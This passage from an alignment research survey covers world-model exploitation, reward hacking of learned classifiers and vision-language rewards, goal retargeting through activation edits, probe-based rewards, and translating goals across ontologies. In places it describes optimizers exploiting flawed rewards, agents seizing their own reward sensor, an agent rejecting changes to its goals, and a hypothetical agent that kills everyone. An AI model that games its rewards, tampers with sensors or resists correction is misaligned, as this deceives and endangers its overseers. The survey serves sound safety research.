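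The world models in this study predict one latent state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same place, since an agent that goes left and then up ends where it would if it went up and then left. The two states therefore can't reveal the individual actions, but in tasks like Wall they do determine the sum. If $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$ and the plan has $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

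$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\rVert^2$$

The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus a multiple of $r(a)$. The check can work without detecting every adversarial plan, as long as it penalizes such plans more than good ones, by enough to outweigh the lower cost that the model wrongly predicts for them.

With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. It did not significantly improve the other six and sometimes lowered their success, as with JEPA-WM on Push-T, which fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time on Wall and Cube.

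These figures are for planners that make one plan and carry it out. An agent that replans can recover from a bad plan. When the agent on Wall replanned once and each search stopped after 10 rounds, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

The round-trip check measures disagreement between actions and predictions, so it wouldn't reject a plan to replace the diamond in the vault with a convincing fake. If a planner proposes selling the diamond and installing a glass copy, the model may predict every step correctly, and the mismatch between the planned actions and the predicted states would be close to zero.

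### What caused the failures on Wall?

Tian and colleagues traced the adversarial plans on Wall to a fault in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. CEM found plans that exploited this error with actions that were too large.

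Correcting the recorded positions removed most of the problem:

| Model used on Wall | Success | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.39 | 52% |
| Released model with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 10% |
| Retrained on positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Retrained on positions read from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

On a set of 50 problems, retraining with the corrected positions reached 0.84, while the same retraining with the original positions reached 0.42, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

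This is the study's most useful result for telling ontology mismatch from ordinary error. The failures came from a wrong number in the data, and correct data fixed them. Before the cause was known, they looked like a deeper problem because the planner was confident, its predicted futures looked realistic, and no score separated the bad plans from the good ones. The faulty model's prediction error on held-out recordings was also normal, presumably because those recordings contained the same mistake. Tian and colleagues did not trace the failures on Reacher and Cube in the same way, so those may have other causes.

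Some planning failures aren't caused by overestimating plans. Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the planner's cost was lower for that solution than for every plan the planner tried. If it was, they call the failure a *search failure*, because a better search might have succeeded; otherwise, they call it a *scoring failure*. On a set of Push-T tasks, 17 of CEM's 20 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had the lowest cost.

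The Metaworld failures also came from the world model rather than from the way the planner measured success. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost function to images of actual outcomes, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, it was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. On new Metaworld tasks, averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

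In their own tests on Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures, so the task doesn't force a planner into adversarial plans. The quality of the model also matters, since storing the Push-T models' numbers less precisely turned most of their search failures into scoring failures.

### Policies that fool a goal classifier

A policy that learns by trial and error also searches for high reward, but over thousands of attempts instead of within one plan. If a goal classifier provides the reward, the policy will tend to find states that the classifier wrongly counts as successes. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that examples of failure collected in advance prevent this only if they cover the entire range of possible states, which is rarely practical.

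One remedy is the retraining method VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. As Luo and colleagues explain, it adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as an example of failure. This sounds as though it would punish real successes as well, but the user's examples of success offset the effect. In a simplified version with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best possible classifier gives a state $s$ the score

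$$D(s) = \frac{p_{+}(s)}{p_{+}(s) + p_{\pi}(s)}$$

where $p_{+}(s)$ is how often the state appears among the user's examples and $p_{\pi}(s)$ is how often it appears among the states the policy visits.

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster and discovers that covering the coaster with its gripper fools the classifier. States with the coaster covered this way make up half of those the policy visits but none of the user's examples, so their score falls to 0. States with the mug on the coaster make up all of the user's examples and, say, a tenth of the visited states, so their score is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. Even if the policy eventually visited only these successful states, their score would fall only to 0.5.

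VICE needs a large number of success examples, sometimes several thousand. Singh and colleagues reduced this number by having the robot ask a person about its own attempts. At regular intervals, it shows the person the state that the classifier rates as the most likely success since the last question,

$$k = \arg\max_t\, \log p(\text{success} \mid s_t)$$

and asks whether the task is complete. A more common approach is to ask about the states the classifier is least sure of, but this worked poorly. The policy gets into trouble only when the classifier wrongly sees success, and those errors are among the states with the highest scores.

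They tested the methods on a real robot arm, with 80 images of success for each task. The robot asked 25 questions while learning to push a mug, 50 while learning to drape a cloth over a box and 75 while learning to put a book on a shelf. The table shows success rates over ten trials of each trained policy.

| Task | Classifier alone | VICE | Questions | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
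| Push the mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape the cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve the book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The two remedies complement each other. VICE uses all of the robot's experience but can't recognize kinds of success missing from the user's images. The questions supply new examples of success but cover only a tiny part of the experience. The classifier's mistakes were ordinary generalization errors, since a few dozen answers from someone looking at images were enough to correct them.

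Neither remedy would catch the glass copy if the person saw only the camera image, because the copy matches the user's own pictures of the diamond.

### Two results with vision-language rewards

Two studies that used vision-language models (VLMs) as a source of reward reached opposite results. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the output of CLIP and found that this reward and the true reward rose together during training. The CLIP reward was always somewhat too generous or inaccurate, but they never saw it keep rising while the true reward fell, at least within their training budget.

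In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a nut on a peg. After every step, they asked a newer model, Qwen3-VL, whether the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

The rewards differed most obviously in how well they separated success from failure before training. Gumbsch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on clips from three demonstrations of the nut task. The model classified 5.3% of the clips where the task was unfinished as successful, but only 0.6% of those where it was finished. A policy could therefore earn more by almost completing the task than by completing it. Baumli and colleagues' reward was accurate enough that pursuing it led toward the goal, and larger CLIP models were more accurate and produced better agents.

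The tasks differed too. Baumli and colleagues had their agents find, lift and move objects in a virtual house, and open apps on a simulated phone. The screen usually makes it obvious whether the right app is open, but only a few pixels distinguish a nut that is fully seated on a peg from one that isn't.

They also computed the reward differently. CLIP had to match the image to the goal better than to other goals that were possible in the same environment. If $f$ is the image's embedding and $g_l$ is the embedding of goal $l$, the agent was rewarded only when

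$$\frac{\exp(f \cdot g_l / \tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f \cdot g_{l'} / \tau)} > \beta$$

where $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants and the sum covers the goal and the alternatives. An image that vaguely resembled every goal earned nothing. The episode also ended as soon as the agent received a reward, so a mistake could pay only once. Gumbsch and colleagues' robot could apparently collect reward for the same mistake at many steps.

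No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The studies also examined different kinds of failure. Baumli and colleagues checked whether the true reward rose and then fell, while the robot arm's true reward never rose. Their result shows that an imperfect reward can guide learning for a while, but a longer or stronger search might still have found its errors.

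Gumbsch and colleagues then improved the reward without retraining the VLM. A second VLM repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and they kept each new version only if it gave better answers on a few demonstrations. They scored an instruction by

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips it correctly rejected and TPR is the share of finished clips it correctly accepted. This puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false rewards. For the nut task, false rewards on the demonstrations fell from 5.3% to zero, while the share of real successes it recognized rose from 0.6% to 14.9%. Robots trained with the improved instructions did better on every task they compared, even though the reward still missed most successes on some of them. In these later experiments the robot received its reward only at the end of an episode, which gave it fewer chances to exploit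 a mistake.

The VLM itself didn't change, so it must already have been able to tell many of the failures from successes, and the problem was partly the wording of the instructions. One instruction that worked refers to a "red stick" although the stick is blue. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that this wording better matches how the VLM represents the scene. If so, it is a small example of translation between two ontologies, found by trial and error.

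Other instructions seem to describe something that merely accompanied success. One, for the task of closing a box with its cover, has the VLM check that the box has been lifted off the table and that a green dot is visible on top. Policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with more sensible instructions. But a policy that learned to lift the open box might also satisfy this instruction, and only three demonstrations did little to rule that out.

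### Are imperfect models always exploitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts model exploitation and reward hacking in the same mathematical form. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect according to two different standards. The two standards conflict if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

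In reward hacking, as defined by Skalse et al. (2022), $J_1$ uses the true reward and $J_2$ uses the learned one, with the same dynamics in both. In model exploitation, the reward is the same in both, but $J_1$ uses the world's true dynamics and $J_2$ uses the world model's. In either case, someone who trusts $J_2$ will prefer the policy that is worse under $J_1$.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in the real world, or all have equal value in one of the two. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open subsets.

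The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the standards rank differently. To avoid this, every change that improves the policy by one standard must also improve it by the other. The paper shows that if this holds throughout even a small region, the two standards must rank all policies the same way.

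The theorem shows that a conflict exists, but not that it is large or that a planner will find it. It also assumes a finite number of states. A policy network with far fewer parameters than the environment has states can't make every small change to its policy separately, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open subset.

Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, every finite set of policies has an imperfect reward function that can't be hacked. The new paper gives a counterexample to the same claim about world models. In the counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three available policies correctly, so there is no imperfect ranking to exploit.

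Small conflicts may not matter in practice, so the paper also asks when a model can avoid large ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world assign to what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

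$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. To rule out conflicts larger than a tenth of the highest possible total at that horizon, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0003 or less in every state. No one could expect a model of Minecraft to meet that bound, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a game with so many hidden details.

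The formula gives the best possible worst-case bound on conflicts, but typical conflicts may be much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the bound was 8.79 and the largest conflict that occurred was 0.66.

### When does exploitation point to an ontology mismatch?

In the definition of model exploitation, the true dynamics and the world model share the same states, actions and reward. The model can still be exploited even though there is nothing to translate between them, so exploitation by a planner is not by itself evidence of ontology mismatch. It shows that a ranking is wrong somewhere, which could result from an error as simple as the one in the recorded positions on Wall.

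Search can also expose a fault in the goal measure when the world model is perfect. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned predictor in Two-Room with an exact one, and the success rate went down. In the failures, the agent stopped at points from which any move straight toward the goal would at first have increased the latent distance. The learned predictor's errors may sometimes have made further movement look worthwhile. Singh's results for the same task also suggest that the goal measure was at fault. The model's prediction 75 steps ahead had only 19% of the error that would come from assuming nothing had moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. Even this fault was not an ontology mismatch, because a probe could read the agent's position from the latent state.

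Search can produce a case that was missing from the data, such as a plan to install a glass copy when no recorded episode contains one. Engineers could check the highest-scoring results, as Singh and colleagues do, but have a jeweler inspect the vault instead of showing someone a picture. They could then classify the error with the usual three tests, using a probe, the jeweler's labels and the judgment of informed people.

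This depends on having a way to check results other than the learned reward. In the experiments above, either a simulator recorded the true outcome or a person could see it. Without such a check, researchers could not tell from rising predicted reward whether the planner was getting better at protecting the diamond or at making copies.

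## Can a goal be attached to a concept already inside a network?

If the vault's world model already has a variable that tracks the diamond, its builders could look for that variable and make it the target of the agent's planning, instead of teaching a reward head what a diamond is. They would still need some correct labels, but only to check that they had found the right variable.

### Retargeting the search

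In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners arrive at the same concepts, so a trained network should contain something close to the human concept. It also assumes that the network contains a general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Someone with good enough tools for reading networks would find both, then make the concept the goal of the search.

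Wentworth expects that finding the concept will be more like writing a description in the network's own vocabulary than picking an item from a list. "What the user intends" may be easier to describe this way than "human values". Engineers would probably have to reattach the goal to the concept regularly during training, to keep a half-formed search from settling on some other goal. The strategy doesn't help with choosing the right goal, and Wentworth wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could then be disastrous.

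The search process is easy to find when engineers have built the planner. In Two-Room, Singh used decoded positions as the planner's target, which was close to retargeting and worked well. But an agent's position is about as clear as a concept can be. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the objection that a network's counterparts of the things people care about may exist but be very fuzzy.

Some commenters on Wentworth's essay doubted that trained networks contain a search process anyone could retarget. Considering every option takes far too much computation, so an efficient network will learn shortcuts, and these may suit only the goal it had in training. The chess program Stockfish, for example, relies on quick estimates of whether a position is winning. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible couldn't use those estimates or its tables of solved endgames.

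Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever square is the target. People also take on new goals all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas. Both sides may be partly right, since a network trained on many goals is more likely to learn general shortcuts than one trained only to win at chess.

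### Training an agent to seek diamonds

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposes using ordinary training to attach the goal. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, an agent first learns to predict large amounts of several kinds of data, which should give it a concept of diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are walking toward diamonds. It starts receiving rewards for approaching a diamond only after these two stages.

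Turner expects this training to reuse the existing concept, because a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, move toward it" requires only a small change to the network. The agent might instead learn to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, the trainers swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the agent for approaching. They could also inspect the network's features, then design scenes in which only the diamond feature separates what to approach from what to avoid. Later tasks, such as chess games and difficult mazes, all end near a diamond, so following the early rule keeps earning reward as the agent becomes more capable.

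Nobody has to define "diamond" exactly, because the agent would steer toward whatever best fits its concept of a typical diamond. Turner is trying to build an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, not one that maximizes them, and it may have other goals too. In the story, the agent eventually kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise is only about whether it ends up making diamonds.

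Critics reply that training on examples of diamonds wouldn't produce a diamond-seeking agent. It might pursue diamonds in situations like those in training and do something unrecognizable elsewhere. They usually compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, though people went on to invent birth control. The agent might come to value glitter, a particular cut of stone, or being near diamonds rather than making more of them. Training on chess and mazes would also reward habits unrelated to diamonds. Once the agent was smart enough to notice conflicts among its goals, the diamond goal might not survive.

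Turner answers that an agent whose decisions depend mostly on what leads to more diamonds would reject any change to its goals that led to fewer. Some defenders add that a child's upbringing is a better comparison than evolution. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to create a world without them. But Turner's answer assumes that the diamond goal is already dominant when the agent begins to reflect, which depends on early training having a lasting influence. One commenter doubted that early training would have this influence in very large networks, where each update changes the weights less, though training on more data might compensate.

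The CoinRun experiments partly support both sides. The agent learned the wrong goal, but moving the coin in a few training levels helped a lot, and Turner's swapped objects would serve the same purpose. We can learn little from these experiments about agents that can reason about their own goals.

Unlike people who watch the vault's camera, Turner's trainers know which objects are glass because they put them in the scene themselves. But swapping objects won't help if a diamond and a glass copy look identical to the agent.

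### Would a dedicated sensor help?

Animals face a similar problem with food. They need sugar and fat, not things that look like them, and their tongues and noses detect sugar and fat chemically. Perhaps an agent could learn about diamonds in the same way, starting from a sensor that responds to the material. The sensor wouldn't respond to a picture of a diamond on a screen, so the agent would learn that the picture isn't a diamond.

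People who make this argument point out that films and video games have replaced much of our real visual experience, while synthetic ingredients have replaced far less of our real food. This suggests that taste is harder to fool than sight, though artificial sweeteners can still fool it. Jewelers have a comparable test, which measures how quickly a stone conducts heat. Glass fails it, but moissanite, a synthetic gem, often passes.

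A sensor also doesn't fully specify a goal. An animal uses up what it eats and has to find more, but an agent rewarded for "tasting" diamond could keep tasting the same one forever. Its designers would need a way to reward it for accumulating diamonds. A capable agent might also discover that its reward comes from the sensor's signal and produce the signal itself, much as AIXI could take over its webcam. The sensor is useful because it supplies information that the cameras leave out, so the network can learn to tell a diamond from glass.

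### Editing the goal of a maze-solving network

Researchers have tried redirecting small trained agents by editing their activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of the cheese's distance from other places in the maze predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. The agent therefore seems to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

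The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

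The researchers then set a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and computed

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of moves on the shortest route to the square and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes each one. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per move, not success rates. If a square ten moves away scores 0.695, the agent has a chance of $0.695^{10}$, or about 3%, of going there without a single wasted move, although it might still arrive by a less direct route.

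The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese to a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The researchers also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

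These edits may be closer to deceiving the agent than to changing its goal. Raising one number in channel 55 resembles showing the agent cheese that isn't there, and Mini and colleagues found that the subtraction usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would make the agent look for something other than cheese.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

Two later studies examined agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The agents have no separate world model, but they seem to plan.

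*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the activations for each square. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off. Together, the predictions usually form connected routes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as if it were using the time to improve its plan.

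To change a plan, they added a probe's own weights to the activations $g$ at a square,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for the answer they wanted, such as "left" or "never". They built levels with a short route and a long one, marked the short route "never" and marked the start of the long route with the right direction. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes.

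| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read a similar agent's plan without probes because many of its channels each stand for moving, or pushing a box, in one direction. In a test on 10,000 moves, they tried to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They explain that the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict a plan without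 being a good way to change it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network plans. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drops paths that run into obstacles. The strongest path then suppresses the others. This is good evidence that training can produce something like the search process Wentworth assumes. This search works for many arrangements of boxes and targets, but it is a search over moves on a grid, so it's hard to see how anyone could point it at a different kind of goal.

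The agent also tends to choose short paths, although this preference isn't stored anywhere as a goal. Its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent a path's length. The agent favors short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. If someone replaced the targets with another goal, the agent would keep this preference even though that person hadn't chosen it.

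### Probe readings as rewards

Engineers can also use a probe's reading as the reward instead of editing activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes work that did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The goal was to get Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter language model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking each claim with a web search is slow and expensive, but a model's activations can contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model's text doesn't reflect it.

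They used LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labeled the claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimate the probability $p$ that a retraction or correction resolves the problem, and the reward is

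$$R = \ell \cdot s \cdot p$$

where $\ell$ and $s$ are the original Gemma's ratings of how readable and relevant the text is. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini for the same purpose would have cost an estimated $344,064.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. Another 13 came from fixing individual claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the same research, reports that inserting corrections reduced false claims by 24.9% even without the training. Much of the improvement therefore came from using probes to decide where to intervene rather than as rewards.

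The probes still found information that Gemma's written answers don't convey well. The researchers had the original model write 256 possible corrections for each false claim. Choosing among them with the reward probes gave success rates nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a model's internal signals as a reward during training.

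Optimizing against a probe can make it a less reliable measure of its target. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, but Gemini's checks showed a real improvement, and the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6). Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that training for more than 360 steps might change this.

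Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so the evaluation would miss any error Gemini made consistently, although the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. If Gemini and its web sources were wrong about something that Gemma represented correctly, training would favor a probe that predicted Gemini's label over a direct translator of what Gemma represents as true.

A robot experiment had a less encouraging result. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studied features inside Octo-Base, a network that controls robot arms, in simulation. The features reflected the task and its current phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the robot choose the candidate actions that scored highest on a reward computed from these features. This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen actions but did not make the robot more successful.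 The network received no further training, so altered activations can't explain the failure.

### What would a successful edit show?

An edit that reliably redirects an agent is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because it shows that the agent's behavior depends on the variable. But it shows this only for the situations the researchers tested, and it doesn't establish what the variable refers to. The mazes contain only walls, a mouse and the cheese, so a channel that responded to any small yellow object would have passed the same tests. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents followed color more than shape. Putting a yellow gem in the maze would show whether channel 55 responds to it, without retraining.

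If the vault's builders found a channel that makes the agent guard whatever place they select, they could test it the same way, by putting a diamond there, then a glass copy, and comparing the readings. This would take less of a jeweler's time than training a reward head, since a few inspected stones might be enough to reject a bad channel. But the builders can only test the channel on fakes they have thought of, and a planner that searches for high readings may find one they haven't.

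## Can a goal be carried over to a new model of the world?

Suppose the vault's builders find the variable that tracks the diamond and define the agent's goal in terms of it. The agent may later replace its world model with a better one that has no such variable. It then has to work out what the goal means in the new model. This is the original form of the ontology identification problem.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can't apply the goal directly. De Blanc proposes a procedure for translating the goal to the new theory.

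### De Blanc's procedure

The procedure works on small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $x$ and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each action and a table $A$ of observation probabilities.

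Call the old model 0 and the new model 1, and let $U$ be the utility function on the old states. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map can split a new state between several old ones, so $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U'(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

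To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict what an action does in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The procedure searches for the maps that minimize

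$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms for observations, but its text describes this version.) The names of the states play no part, so the map depends only on how the two models behave.

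In de Blanc's worked example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points. To one decimal place, the best map was

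$$\phi \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column is a new square and each row an old one. The ends match the ends, and the new middle square is half the old second square and half the old third. The translated utility is 1 for the fifth square and 0 for the rest, so the agent still goes to the right end. If the old utilities had been 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new ones would be 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

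The two models don't fit together perfectly, even in this tiny example. If the agent moves right from the middle of the five squares, it reaches the fourth. Predicting this move by translating into the old model and back gives only a 36% probability of reaching the fourth square, with 50% for the right end and 14% for staying in the middle.

The goal carries over mainly because the agent can see the right end of the corridor, which forces the map to match the old end with the new one. The goal might not carry over as well for the vault's owner. Suppose the old model has one state for a diamond on the pedestal, and the new model distinguishes a diamond from a glass copy. If the two look the same on camera and respond to the agent's actions in the same way, $\phi$ will map both to the old state, and the copy will get full utility.

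De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and the search often got stuck on maps that were not the best available. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the two models use time steps of different lengths or have continuous states.

### Does an agent ever have to abandon its ontology?

Christiano pointed out in a forum discussion that some agents can never have this kind of crisis. If an agent's initial hypotheses and its utility function use the same ontology, everything it can believe is stated in that ontology. When surprising evidence arrives, the agent either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to reproduce the evidence in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic did. Its utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer refer to what the designers had in mind.

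De Blanc partly anticipates this point in his plan for practical use. The programmers would describe a family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before turning the agent on. The agent would then never need a new utility function, but the programmers would have to include a model close to the truth in the family.

Another suggestion is to let the agent predict with any model but judge outcomes only in its original concepts. This keeps the goal from changing. But the agent would still have to translate the new model's predictions into the old concepts, which is what $\phi$ does.

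Theorists have also proposed ways to apply a utility function to a new theory without a complete map from the old one. The agent could match a description of diamond against each new model, as Hibbard proposed. It could also look for whatever usually causes pictures of diamonds, or ask its programmers. Each method requires the agent to first locate something else in the new model. An agent that knew its programmers only as things made of classical carbon atoms would have as much trouble finding them among quantum fields as it had finding diamonds.

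Christiano also argued that an AI has to extend its values to new situations long before it revises its model of physics, and that if this goes well early on, it will very probably keep going well. That seems plausible for an AI that learns its goal indirectly, but not for one whose utility function is fixed to particular variables.

### Which concepts are certain to translate?

De Blanc's procedure finds the best map it can, which may still be a bad one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good map must exist. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with entirely different hidden variables. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI, or they could be one agent before and after it changes models. The question is when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's,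 whatever variable Bob uses.

The answer depends on two properties. A variable $\Lambda$ has *mediation* if it explains all the dependence between the observations, so that they are independent once we know it:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A variable $\Lambda'$ has *redundancy* if either observation is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

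A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in a distant region, and measuring either region is enough to find the temperature.

Their first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Given the value of the mediator $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both are equal to $\Lambda'$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

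Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable explains all the dependence between the observations. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it and translation is possible.

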